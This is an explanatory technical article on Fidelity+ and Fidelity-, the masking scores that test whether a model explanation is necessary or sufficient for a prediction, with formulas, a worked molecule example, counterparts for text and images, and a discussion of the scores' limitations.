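# Fidelity+ and Fidelity-: Masking Tests of Whether an Explanation Is Necessary and Sufficient for a Model's Prediction

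## How the two scores are computed

Fidelity+ and Fidelity- are two scores for judging explanations that mark parts of a machine-learning model's input, such as pixels of a photograph or bonds of a molecule, as important to its prediction. To compute Fidelity+, an evaluator removes the marked parts, runs the model again and records how far the prediction falls. To compute Fidelity-, the evaluator does the same but removes everything except the marked parts. Researchers take a large Fidelity+ as a sign that the marked parts were necessary for the prediction, and a small Fidelity- as a sign that they were sufficient. The names come from work on graph neural networks, which take networks of connected items as input. People who work with text, images and tables run nearly the same tests under other names.

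### From a prediction to an explanation set

The model is usually a classifier, a function *f* that takes an input and returns a probability for each of several classes. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the numbers inside *f* until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples. After that, *f* stays fixed, and both scores use it only by running it on inputs, as many times as needed.

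A feature attribution explains one prediction by giving each input feature (a pixel, word, table column, node or edge) an importance score. The method that produces these scores is called an explainer. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020), the survey that set out Fidelity+ and Fidelity- in their usual form, groups graph explainers by how they compute importance. Some take the gradient of the output with respect to each feature. Others perturb the input and measure how the output changes, pass the output score backwards through the layers, or fit a simpler model to the neighbourhood of one input and take the explanation from that model.

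These methods often disagree about the same prediction of the same model. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained text classifiers on random strings of full stops and commas with random labels, so neither position nor symbol carried information about the class. One gradient method still usually put its top score at the start of the string, while a more elaborate one spread its top scores across positions but gave them to full stops more often than to commas. Anyone using an explainer therefore needs a way to check it.

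Judging an explanation by whether it makes sense to people is a poor check. Yuan and colleagues object that it is slow and subjective, and that nobody has the true explanation to compare with. It also tests whether an explanation is *plausible*, meaning that it matches what people think the right reasons are, rather than *faithful*, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model relies on. An explanation that highlights a known toxic group in a molecule may seem right to a chemist, but it is unfaithful if the model has learned to rely on the molecule's size instead. Fidelity+ and Fidelity- attempt to measure faithfulness, and they require only the model, with no human annotation or known right answer.

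Both scores need a clean division of the input into important and unimportant features, whereas most explainers return a continuous score for each. The evaluator has to cut. The features above the cut form the explanation set, written *S*, and all the others form its complement. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, a framework for comparing explainers on graphs, describe several ways to cut:

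- A threshold keeps every feature that scores above a fixed value. Explainers use their scales differently, so a threshold of 0.5 may mark half the graph for one method and nothing at all for another.
- A fixed share keeps, say, the top 30% of features. The set then grows with the input: 3 edges out of 10, but 30 out of 100.
- A top-*k* rule keeps the *k* highest-scoring features whatever the size of the input. Amara and colleagues prefer it, on the ground that people cannot take in an explanation beyond a certain size.

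Kamp and colleagues set *k* to 1 and kept a single token out of 20. One can also skip the cutoff and use the scores as weights between 0 and 1, which leaves each edge in the graph at partial strength. Yuan and colleagues warn that these intermediate values may add new meaning or noise to the input, and their formulas assume that each mask value is either 0 or 1.

### Removing a feature

The evaluator then writes *S* as a mask *m*, a list with a 1 for each feature in *S* and a 0 for each feature outside it. The complementary mask, 1 − *m*, swaps the ones and zeros. Applying a mask leaves the features marked 1 unchanged and blanks the rest. *FlowX* (2022), which introduces an explainer for graphs, masks edges by setting every masked-out edge to 0.

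What blanking does depends on the model. A graph neural network (GNN) gives each node a list of numbers, its state, which at the start describes only that node: for an atom, which element it is, and so on. In each layer, every node collects the states of its neighbours and uses them to update its own. In the notation of Calderaro, Lo Bosco and colleagues (2024), in *The GECo Algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation*, the state *H* of node *i* after layer *k* + 1 is

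$$H_i^{k+1} = \text{UPDATE}\left(H_i^{k},\ \text{AGGREGATE}\left(\{H_j^{k} : j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\}\right)\right)$$

where $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of neighbours of *i*. After three layers a node's state reflects everything up to three steps away. To classify a single node, the model reads off that node's final state. To classify a whole graph it first pools the states of all the nodes; Calderaro and colleagues take their average and feed it to a last layer that returns class probabilities. If an evaluator sets an edge to 0, its two ends stop exchanging messages, and the change spreads through later layers to nodes further off. The nodes at the two ends stay in the graph, though, and still count in the average.

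Pixels can't be deleted from an image the way edges can be deleted from a graph, so the evaluator replaces them with black, grey, the mean colour or a blur. A word may be deleted or replaced with a special mask token. The substitute is called the replacement value, or in many papers the baseline. Any of these choices may produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the model's training data, such as a photograph with many blacked-out patches. The model's output may then fall because the input is unusual, not because it lost evidence. Researchers who use the scores today are aware of this problem. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), for example, reports both scores but uses them only to compare methods under the same removal procedure.

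### The formulas

Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019) brought the removal test to graph networks in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*. They adapted several explainers from image models and tried them on five data sets. Two consisted of scene graphs, whose nodes are objects in a photograph, and the task was to tell town from country or indoors from outdoors. The other three consisted of molecules. For each explainer, they blanked every node with importance above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and called the resulting loss of classification accuracy "fidelity". They also introduced a first measure of sparsity, the share of nodes that an explainer leaves unmarked.

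Their results show why fidelity has to be reported with sparsity. On a set of molecules tested for toxicity, the plain gradient method had the highest fidelity, a loss of 0.53 in accuracy. But its sparsity was about 0.2%, because its maps for the two classes together marked nearly every atom. A rival method with a sparsity of 31% had a fidelity of only 0.12.

Yuan and colleagues renamed this test Fidelity+, set Fidelity- beside it and gave each score in two versions. Take *N* inputs. For the *i*-th, let $V_i$ be the set of all its features, $S_i$ the explanation set, $\bar{S}_i$ the complement, and $y_i$ the class that the model originally predicted. In this notation, which is a little simpler than that of Yuan and colleagues, the probability versions are

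$$\text{Fidelity+}^{\,prob} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[p_i(V_i) - p_i(\bar{S}_i)\right]$$

$$\text{Fidelity-}^{\,prob} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[p_i(V_i) - p_i(S_i)\right]$$

where $p_i(A)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $y_i$ when the evaluator keeps only the features in the set $A$. The accuracy versions look only at which class comes out on top:

$$\text{Fidelity+}^{\,acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbb{1}(c_i(V_i) = y_i) - \mathbb{1}(c_i(\bar{S}_i) = y_i)\right]$$

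$$\text{Fidelity-}^{\,acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbb{1}(c_i(V_i) = y_i) - \mathbb{1}(c_i(S_i) = y_i)\right]$$

Here $c_i(A)$ is the class that the model predicts from the features in $A$ alone, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. Sparsity is

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - \frac{|S_i|}{|V_i|}\right]$$

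with $|S_i|$ the number of features in the explanation set and $|V_i|$ the number of features in the whole input.

Better explanations have a higher Fidelity+ and a lower Fidelity-, although the name "fidelity" suggests that higher is better for both. Neither score means much without the sparsity, because a large enough explanation set scores well on both. Yuan and colleagues therefore advise comparing explainers only at the same sparsity.

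Since $y_i$ is the model's own prediction, the first indicator in the accuracy versions is always 1, and each score reduces to the share of inputs on which the predicted class changes. For one input, the result is 0 or 1, which is how *Zorro* (2021), another paper on explaining graph networks, writes it. The "validity" of an explanation in *Zorro* is 1 minus the accuracy version of Fidelity-. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) lists the same quantity as a separate measure called "explanation accuracy", defined as the share of inputs on which the explanation alone yields the original class.

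The true label can also replace $y_i$. Amara and colleagues use the predicted class when the aim is to understand the model, and the true label when the aim is to learn about the data, such as what makes a transaction fraudulent. The choice matters for inputs the model gets wrong. If removing the marked features turns a wrong answer into a right one, the original formula with the true label gives −1, but Amara and colleagues take the absolute value and count it as +1.

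### A molecule with ten bonds

Suppose a GNN classifies molecules as mutagenic (liable to cause genetic mutations) or not, and its input is nitrotoluene. Chemists often draw this molecule without its hydrogen atoms, which gives a graph with ten edges. Six edges form a ring of carbon atoms, one connects another carbon to the ring, and three belong to a nitro group, connecting the ring to a nitrogen atom and that nitrogen to two oxygens. The model gives a probability of 0.90 that the molecule is mutagenic. An explainer marks the three edges of the nitro group.

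The evaluator removes those three edges, and the model returns 0.35. With the three marked edges alone, it returns 0.80. (All these probabilities are invented.) Then

- Fidelity+ is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55,
- Fidelity- is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10,
- sparsity is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

There are two classes, so the prediction flips when the probability of "mutagenic" drops below 0.5. Removing the nitro group lowers this probability to 0.35 and flips the prediction, so the accuracy version of Fidelity+ is 1. Keeping only the nitro group gives a probability of 0.80 and preserves the prediction, so the accuracy version of Fidelity- is 0. The nitro group is a good explanation by either version of the scores. It is also plausible, since chemists associate nitro groups with mutagenic compounds.

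The set-up is close to actual practice. Researchers have long tested explainers on collections of compounds with known mutagenic effects, and *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) applies the removal half of the procedure to one such collection. It considers only the compounds labelled mutagenic, masking the edges of each explanation and recording the drop in the model's confidence.

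The accuracy version ignores the size of the change in probability, and it is hard to predict whether it will understate or overstate the effect of a removal. If the removal had lowered the molecule's probability from 0.90 to 0.55, the accuracy version of Fidelity+ would be 0 despite the fall of 0.35. For a borderline molecule that fell from 0.51 to 0.49, it would be 1, even though the fall was only 0.02. Yuan and colleagues call the probability version more sensitive and use it in their experiments. Amara and colleagues report the accuracy version, which they consider better suited to classification.

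The range of the probability-based scores depends on the model's original probability. A probability of 0.90 cannot fall by more than 0.90 or rise by more than 0.10, so both scores for this molecule must lie between −0.10 and 0.90. A molecule with an original probability of 0.60 cannot score above 0.60 on Fidelity+, even if its explanation is perfect. An average over many inputs therefore depends partly on how confident the model was in its original predictions.

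Negative scores are valid. A negative Fidelity- means that the model is more confident with the explanation set alone than with the whole input. If the nitro group by itself gave 0.97, Fidelity- would be −0.07, which suggests that the ring and the extra carbon weighed slightly against the prediction. Yuan and colleagues turned tweets into graphs of words, trained a GNN to recognise their sentiment, and tested SubgraphX, an explainer that searches for the most important connected piece of a graph. At a sparsity of 0.7, its Fidelity- was about −0.11, compared with 0.28 for edges marked at random. A negative Fidelity+ is a worse sign for an explainer, because it means that removing the supposedly important features made the model more confident in its original prediction.

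### One function, two places to look

The two scores are less independent than their names suggest. Removing *S* and keeping only the complement of *S* are the same operation, and they produce the same masked input. For a single input, where the index *i* can go,

$$\text{Fidelity+}(S) = p(V) - p(\bar{S}) = \text{Fidelity-}(\bar{S})$$

If the explanation in the example were the seven unmarked edges instead, keeping only those edges would give a probability of 0.35, so their Fidelity- would be 0.55. Removing them would leave the nitro group and a probability of 0.80, so their Fidelity+ would be 0.10. These are the nitro group's two scores swapped, and the sparsity falls from 0.7 to 0.3. The accuracy versions swap in the same way. Both scores are computed from one function, which assigns a probability to each subset of features. Scoring an explanation means evaluating that function on the full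 input, the explanation set and the complement.

The identity holds only if the evaluator removes features in the same way both times, which is easy to get wrong on graphs. For example, there are two ways to keep only the seven edges of the ring and the extra carbon. Setting the three nitro edges to 0 leaves a graph of ten atoms, in which the nitrogen and the two oxygens have no edges but still enter the average. Cutting out the seven edges as a separate subgraph, along with the atoms they touch, leaves a graph of seven carbons. A GNN may well give these two graphs different probabilities. Switching between edges and nodes raises a similar problem. The 2026 paper on Aumann-Shapley attribution converts edge explanations into node explanations by taking the end points of the top edges. Under that rule, the three nitro edges become four atoms, one of which belongs to the ring, and removing them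 breaks the ring open.

### A single number for both

Because people like to rank explainers, Amara and colleagues combine the two scores into one, the characterization score. It is the weighted harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 minus Fidelity-:

$$\text{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{Fidelity+}} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \text{Fidelity-}}}$$

The weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The subtraction turns Fidelity- round so that high is good in both terms. For the molecule the terms are 0.55 and 0.90, and equal weights give

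$$\text{charact} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.5}{0.55} + \dfrac{0.5}{0.90}} \approx 0.68$$

The ordinary average would be 0.725. A harmonic mean gives more influence to the smaller term, and Amara and colleagues chose it for that reason, following the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If removing the nitro group had lowered the probability by only 0.05, the ordinary average would still be 0.475, but the characterization score would drop to about 0.09. The weights let an evaluator emphasise one term. Putting 0.8 on Fidelity+ lowers the molecule's score to about 0.60, and putting 0.8 on the other term raises it to about 0.80.

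Amara and colleagues call an explanation necessary if its Fidelity+ is close to 1, sufficient if its Fidelity- is close to 0, and a "characterization" of the prediction if it is both. These definitions suit the accuracy version, which is 0 or 1 on a single input and gives the nitro group a perfect score of 1. The formula works less well with probabilities, because a negative Fidelity- pushes the second term above 1 and a negative Fidelity+ leaves the harmonic mean with no sensible meaning.

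Other papers have nonetheless adopted the score. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026) uses it with equal weights on graphs of computer programs, which average more than 63,000 nodes in one of its data sets. Readers should check each paper's definitions before comparing numbers, because some differ. For example, *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) swaps the names Fidelity+ and Fidelity-.

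### The same tests on text and images

For text, the standard pair comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven data sets in which people had highlighted the passages that support each answer. The highlighted passages serve to measure plausibility: how far does the model's rationale, the snippet it offers as its reason, overlap with the human one? For faithfulness DeYoung and colleagues drew on earlier work in language processing and defined two further measures. With $x$ the text, $r$ the rationale and $m(\cdot)_j$ the probability of the predicted class *j*, they are

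$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

DeYoung and colleagues' comprehensiveness and "sufficiency" are the probability versions of Fidelity+ and Fidelity- for a single input. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low "sufficiency", and a rationale that suffices perfectly has a sufficiency of 0. DeYoung and colleagues interpret comprehensiveness slightly differently from the graph literature. They use it to test whether the rationale included *all* the features necessary for the prediction, while Amara and colleagues use the same subtraction to test whether the features in the explanation were necessary for the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues described how best to measure faithfulness as an open question.

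Researchers working with images usually avoid choosing a single size for the explanation set. *RISE* (2018) introduced a pair of curves. For the deletion curve, the evaluator removes pixels from most to least important and plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed. If the ranking is good, the curve drops early and the area under it is small. For the insertion curve, the evaluator starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order, so a good ranking gives a steep rise and a large area. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) applies both curves to models that locate objects in images, replacing the class probability with the similarity between the original detection and the new one.

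| Type of input | Remove the marked features | Keep only the marked features |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | Fidelity+ (high is good) | Fidelity- (low is good) |
| Text | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
| Images | Area under the deletion curve (low is good) | Area under the insertion curve (high is good) |

For images, a lower deletion curve and a higher insertion curve are better, the reverse of Fidelity+ and Fidelity-, because the curves plot the probability that remains rather than the probability lost. After the top *k* pixels are removed, the deletion curve equals the original probability minus the Fidelity+ of those pixels. At the same *k*, the insertion curve equals the original probability minus their Fidelity-. If the curves were drawn for the molecule, using edges instead of pixels, the deletion curve would be at 0.35 and the insertion curve at 0.80 at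 three edges out of ten. The area under the deletion curve is therefore the original probability minus the average Fidelity+ over all sizes of explanation set, and the area under the insertion curve is the original probability minus the average Fidelity-.

Averaging over all sizes means the evaluator doesn't have to choose *k*, but it gives weight to sets so large that nobody would offer them as an explanation. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that stop early, for this or other reasons, and use only the top 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. The paper's definitions also allow different replacement values for insertion and deletion. If the values differ, the complement identity no longer holds, because blanking the top pixels and keeping only the others produce different images.

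## What the scores say about necessity and sufficiency

Fidelity+ and Fidelity- cannot establish that an explanation is necessary or sufficient in the strict sense, and some explanations score badly for reasons unrelated to their quality.

### Every change, or one change

Split an input *x* into the features in the explanation set, $x_S$, and those in the complement, $x_{\bar{S}}$, and let *c* be the class that the model predicts. The explanation set is strictly sufficient if no change to the complement alters the prediction:

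$$c(x_S, z) = c(x) \quad \text{for every } z$$

It is strictly necessary if every change to the explanation set alters the prediction:

$$c(z, x_{\bar{S}}) \neq c(x) \quad \text{for every } z \neq x_S$$

Here *z* stands for any values that the changed features could take. The evaluator tries only one *z* for each condition, the replacement values. The nitrotoluene molecule has three edges in the nitro group and seven outside it. There are 127 ways to delete one or more of the outside edges, and Fidelity- tests only the one that deletes all seven. There are seven ways to delete one or more edges from the nitro group, and Fidelity+ tests only the one that deletes all three.

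A single counterexample refutes a strict condition. If the prediction stays the same when the nitro group is removed, the group is not strictly necessary, and if the prediction changes when only the nitro group is left, the group is not strictly sufficient. A good score means only that the evaluator tried one change and found no counterexample, which is not enough to establish the condition.

*Zorro* gives an example of a misleadingly good score. A graph has four nodes, each carrying a number between −2 and 3, and the model returns class 1 if the numbers add up to zero or more. An explanation that marks two of the nodes has a perfect Fidelity- because the prediction stays the same when the evaluator sets the other two to 0. But setting one of those two to −2 instead changes the prediction. *Zorro* therefore repeatedly fills the unmarked features with random values from the data set and records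 how often the predicted class stays the same. It also tested GNNExplainer, which learns a mask that preserves the prediction, on a citation network of scientific papers. GNNExplainer's explanations kept the class for 89% of nodes when the unmarked features were set to zero, but only 71% of the time when they were filled with random values.

Logical necessity and sufficiency also differ from the scores in scope, because they apply to all cases rather than to individual predictions. If a nitro group were necessary for mutagenicity, every mutagenic molecule would have one. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, counted the cases in a standard collection of 4,337 molecules. Of the mutagenic ones, 448 have a nitro group attached to a benzene ring and 1,953 do not. Another 83 molecules have the group but are not mutagenic. The group is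 therefore neither necessary nor sufficient in general, though it may well decide the prediction for a particular molecule.

Fidelity+ tests whether an explanation is necessary for the prediction on one particular molecule, with the rest of that molecule's structure held fixed. Averaging the scores over many molecules doesn't produce a general rule about which parts are necessary, because each molecule has its own explanation set.

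### Two features, two models

Two simple models illustrate the difference between necessity and sufficiency. Both receive an input that contains two features, A and B. The OR model outputs 1 if either feature is present, and the AND model outputs 1 only if both are. Otherwise, each model outputs 0.

| Model | Explanation set | Fidelity+ | Fidelity- | What the scores suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
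| OR | {A} | 0 | 0 | Sufficient, not necessary |
| OR | {A, B} | 1 | 0 | Sufficient and necessary |
| AND | {A} | 1 | 1 | Necessary, not sufficient |
| AND | {A, B} | 1 | 0 | Sufficient and necessary |

The scores for {A} are correct in both models. In the OR model, the output stays at 1 when the evaluator removes A, because B remains, and also when the evaluator keeps only A. In the AND model, the output falls to 0 in both cases.

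The scores for {A, B} are perfect in both models, even though the models depend on A and B differently. In the AND model, removing either one changes the output. In the OR model, only removing both does. A Fidelity+ of 1 therefore supports only the claim that the output required something in the explanation set, which is weaker than the claim people tend to draw from it.

Searching for the smallest set that passes each test distinguishes the two models. The smallest set whose removal changes the output is {A, B} in the OR model and one feature in the AND model. The smallest set that preserves the output on its own is one feature in the OR model and {A, B} in the AND model. *RACE* (Yao and Zhao, 2026), an explainer for graphs with several types of edge, includes such a search. After finding a set of edges whose deletion changes a prediction, it restores the edges one at a time and keeps an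 edge restored if the prediction remains changed. In the AND model, this would reduce {A, B} to a single feature.

Trained networks show both patterns. Tan and colleagues used a synthetic task in which a GNN has to recognise which nodes of a graph belong to six-edge cycles attached to a tree. One explainer they tested, CF-GNNExplainer, searches for a small deletion that changes the prediction. On average, its explanations contained 47% of the cycle's edges. Removing those edges changed every prediction, while keeping only those edges preserved 32% of predictions. This is like the AND model on a larger scale, since a cycle with an edge missing is no longer a cycle. All four explainers they compared scored 100% on the removal test, so their scores on that test could not be used to rank them.

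Redundant evidence, as in the OR model, also appears to be common. *Zorro* searched for multiple explanations of the same prediction by excluding whatever it had already selected and repeating the search. Each explanation is a selection of nodes and of features at those nodes, and two explanations are disjoint if they share no node-feature pair. About half of the 300 nodes examined in each setting had between two and ten disjoint explanations, each preserving the prediction under at least 85% of random fillings.

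If two disjoint sets are each sufficient for the prediction, removing one doesn't change the prediction, because the other remains. Both sets then have a Fidelity+ near zero, although each correctly identifies evidence that the model can use. *Zorro* raises this as an objection to Fidelity-, but by its own definitions the objection applies to Fidelity+, which is high only when nothing outside the explanation is sufficient. Disjoint explanations can all do well on Fidelity-, so two explainers that mark different parts of the same input may both be right, and the sufficiency test gives no reason to choose between them.

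### When one score determines the other

In both toy models the features interact: the effect of removing A depends on whether B is there. Without interaction, the two scores contain the same information. Suppose the output is a starting value *b* plus a fixed contribution $w_j$ from each feature that the evaluator keeps:

$$p(A) = b + \sum_{j \in A} w_j$$

where *A* is now any set of features. Removing the explanation set loses the contributions of its members, and keeping only the explanation set loses all the others:

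$$\text{Fidelity+}(S) = \sum_{j \in S} w_j \qquad \text{Fidelity-}(S) = \sum_{j \in \bar{S}} w_j$$

Together these sums cover every feature once, so

$$\text{Fidelity+}(S) + \text{Fidelity-}(S) = \sum_{j \in V} w_j = p(V) - p(\varnothing)$$

where $p(\varnothing)$ is the output for the emptied input. The right-hand side does not depend on the explanation. If one explainer beats another by 0.1 on Fidelity+ for some input, it beats it by exactly 0.1 on Fidelity- too. Reporting both scores, or combining them into a characterization score, adds no second piece of evidence.

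For a model of any kind, the sum has one further term:

$$\text{Fidelity+}(S) + \text{Fidelity-}(S) = p(V) - p(\varnothing) + I(S)$$

$$I(S) = p(V) - p(S) - p(\bar{S}) + p(\varnothing)$$

$I(S)$ measures the interaction between the explanation set and its complement. It is positive if their joint effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and negative if they duplicate each other. For the set {A}, it is +1 in the AND model, where the scores sum to 2, and −1 in the OR model, where they sum to 0. Interaction among the members of *S* does not affect $I(S)$, so {A, B} has the same scores in both models.

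An evaluator can compute the interaction by running the model once more, on the emptied input. For nitrotoluene, the scores were 0.55 and 0.10, which sum to 0.65, and the original probability was 0.90. If the model gave the molecule a probability of 0.25 with all ten edges removed, the interaction would be zero. A probability of 0.40 would make the interaction +0.15, meaning that the nitro group and the rest of the molecule reinforce each other, while 0.10 would make it −0.15, a sign that they overlap.

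Some of the interaction may come from the probability scale. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, adds up contributions to the log-odds and converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. If A and B each add 4 to the log-odds and the starting value is −6, the model gives 0.88 for both features together and 0.12 for either one alone, so {A} scores 0.76 on both measures and the model resembles AND. If the starting value is 0, the model gives more than 0.99 for both features and 0.98 for either one alone, so {A} scores about 0.02 on both measures and the model resembles OR. A and B contribute the same amounts to the log-odds in both cases. If the evaluator computed the scores from log-odds instead of probabilities, their sum would again be constant.

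### Marking everything and removing everything

An explainer that marks the whole input gets a Fidelity- of zero, because keeping the whole input leaves the prediction unchanged. Its Fidelity+ is $p(V) - p(\varnothing)$, the largest possible value in a model where every feature supports the prediction. *Zorro* and Tan and colleagues point out that this explanation is useless because it doesn't identify which parts mattered.

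Some published explanations mark almost the whole graph. *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2024) tested INSIDE-GNN, an explainer that finds patterns in a network's hidden layers and marks the nodes where they occur. One of the data sets, BA2, has 1,000 artificial graphs. Each contains either a cycle of five nodes or a "house", which is a square with a triangle on top, and the GNN predicts which. Three versions of INSIDE-GNN had a Fidelity- of 0.000 on these graphs, but their sparsity was between 0.002 and 0.011, so they had marked almost every node.

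Comparing explainers at equal sparsity rules out the extreme case, but an explanation can still include irrelevant edges without lowering its scores. The whole input also does not always give the highest Fidelity+. Yao and Zhao studied a network of papers with two types of edge, one for shared authors and one for shared keywords. Deleting both types changed 14% of the predictions, but 18% changed under at least one of the possible deletions. The predicted class of some papers therefore changed when only one type was deleted but not when both were. For these papers, marking that one type as the explanation gives a higher Fidelity+ than marking both.

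A classifier must return some class even for an emptied input, and for many inputs this default class is the one the model originally predicted. Removing everything from such an input leaves the prediction unchanged, so an explanation that marks the whole input has a Fidelity+ of zero in the accuracy version. A smaller explanation can score higher only if the remaining features lead the model to predict another class. A low Fidelity+ on these inputs is therefore no evidence that the marked features were unimportant. Fidelity- is too easy to satisfy on the same inputs, because an explanation that marks nothing preserves the prediction.

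*Zorro* reports experiments on three citation networks with four types of GNN, in which the empty explanation preserved the prediction for 8% to 50% of nodes. The highest figures came from PubMed, the network with the fewest classes. The four-node example has the same flaw, because an all-zero input sums to zero, which the model puts in class 1.

Averaging scores over several classes can completely hide the default class. On BA2, the three INSIDE-GNN versions with near-total masks had a Fidelity+ of 0.494, which looks middling. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also report Fidelity+ for each class. Removing the marked features changed the prediction for every graph that the model had classified as a house, and for none that it had classified as a cycle. The model classified any graph as a cycle once nearly all its features were gone, so 0.494 was the share of graphs it had originally classified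 as houses.

Apart from those three versions, every explainer in the comparison had this same number, 0.494, as its Fidelity- on BA2, whether it kept five edges, ten edges or a weighted mask. Most likely, nothing they kept was enough to move the model away from its default prediction. All the house graphs would then fail the test and all the cycle graphs would pass it, whatever the explainer had marked.

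Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues base their explanation on the shapes. They argue that deleting parts of a cycle can never produce a house, because a house contains a triangle and making one would require adding an edge. This is true of the graphs, but the model can still classify what remains of a cycle as a house. When INSIDE-GNN marked only the top five edges, removing them led the model to classify 84% of the cycle graphs as houses. With ten edges removed, the figure fell to 0.4%. The default class on BA2 therefore depends on how many edges the evaluator removes. These figures are also favourable to INSIDE-GNN, since Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues chose whichever mask gave the highest Fidelity+.

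Scores on real molecules show similar gaps. On BBBP, a set of molecules classified by permeability, one version of INSIDE-GNN had a Fidelity+ of 0.965 for molecules predicted negative and 0.137 for those predicted positive. Positive molecules make up about three quarters of the set, so the overall score was only 0.295. A reader who saw only the overall score might conclude that the explanations were poor for both classes.

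A related failure occurs when the evaluator can remove only part of the input. Yao and Zhao delete edges but leave each node's own features unchanged. Across their three main data sets, no deletion of edge types changed the prediction for 66% to 83% of the correctly classified nodes. In many of these cases, the node's own features are probably enough to keep the prediction the same. RACE labels these cases as having no answer, which is more informative than giving a Fidelity+ of zero to whichever edges ranked highest.

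### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Some researchers interpret the two tests more ambitiously, using the theory of causation. In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, first published in 2000), Jin Tian and Judea Pearl define three quantities for a cause *X* and an effect *Y* that are each either present (1) or absent (0). $Y_{1}$ is the value *Y* would take if we set *X* to 1, and $Y_{0}$ is the value it would take if we set *X* to 0.

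- The probability of necessity is $PN = P(Y_{0} = 0 \mid X = 1, Y = 1)$. Given that cause and effect both occurred, it is the chance that the effect would not have occurred without the cause.
- The probability of sufficiency is $PS = P(Y_{1} = 1 \mid X = 0, Y = 0)$. Given that neither occurred, it is the chance that the cause would have brought about the effect.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is $PNS = P(Y_{1} = 1, Y_{0} = 0)$, the chance that the effect would follow the cause both ways.

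Courts and epidemiologists use the probability of necessity (PN) when deciding whether an exposure caused a disease. For a worker who handled a chemical and fell ill, PN is the probability that the worker would have stayed healthy without handling it. For a healthy worker who never handled the chemical, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that handling it would have made that worker ill.

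Tan and colleagues applied the terms probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) to graph explanations. Their PN is the accuracy version of Fidelity+, and their PS is 1 minus the accuracy version of Fidelity-. Their $F_{NS}$, the harmonic mean of PN and PS, is the characterization score with equal weights.

On each of three data sets where the right explanation is known, $F_{NS}$ ranked the explainers in the same order as their overlap with that explanation did. The agreement is encouraging, but there were only four explainers to rank. Also, one of the data sets was a selection from the molecule collection that left out mutagens without the nitrobenzene structure and non-mutagens with it. This selection made the structure necessary and sufficient for the mutagen label, so the result is little evidence of how the measure performs when several different structures can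 lead to the same label.

In *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022) make a more careful case for the causal reading. They treat the GNN as a structural causal model, a set of variables with a function that computes each one from its causes. The edges and node features determine the first hidden layer, that layer and the edges determine the next, and so on up to the prediction. An evaluator who overwrites the edges is intervening on this system in the full causal sense. The evaluator can rerun the GNN without the nitro group, whereas an epidemiologist can't observe how the same patient would have fared without an exposure.

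Cai and colleagues count every other choice of edges and features as the absence of an explanation, and without further knowledge they treat these choices as equally likely. Their explainer therefore averages over many alternatives. In one of their examples, a molecule has a 0.93 probability of being mutagenic with only the explanation present, and between 0.38 and 0.44 under three alternatives. To evaluate explanations, however, they use ordinary Fidelity+ and Fidelity-, with one removal each.

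Cai and colleagues maximise a lower bound on PNS, because they can't compute PNS itself. The bound has a simple relation to the two scores. Write $\hat{y}$ for the original prediction, $Y_S$ for the outcome with only the explanation present and $Y_{\bar{S}}$ for the outcome with it absent. Then

$$PNS \geq \max\{0,\ P(Y_{\bar{S}} \neq \hat{y}) + P(Y_S = \hat{y}) - 1\}$$

If absence means the single removal that Fidelity+ uses, and the two terms are the model's output probabilities, the second expression in the braces becomes $p(S) - p(\bar{S})$, which equals Fidelity+ minus Fidelity-. For nitrotoluene, it is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) restates the bounds that Tian and Pearl proved, including an upper bound on PNS that requires only interventions. This upper bound is the smaller of $P(Y_S = \hat{y})$ and $P(Y_{\bar{S}} \neq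 \hat{y})$, which are 0.80 and 0.65 here, so PNS lies between 0.45 and 0.65.

Those figures depend on treating the class as a random draw from the model's output probabilities. A trained GNN normally returns the same class every time for the same input. If the outcome is the predicted class, the nitro group passes both tests with certainty and its PNS for this one removal is 1. Both calculations use the same model and the same runs, and the results differ only because the outcome is defined differently.

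Determinism is also a problem for PN and PS, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, because each is conditional on facts that may not hold for the graph in question. This is clearer for PS, which assumes that the explanation is absent and the model predicts another class. To estimate PS, an evaluator would have to attach a nitro group to molecules that the model classifies as harmless. Fidelity- instead starts from a molecule that already has the group and gets the prediction, then removes everything else. A group might pass one of these tests and fail the other.

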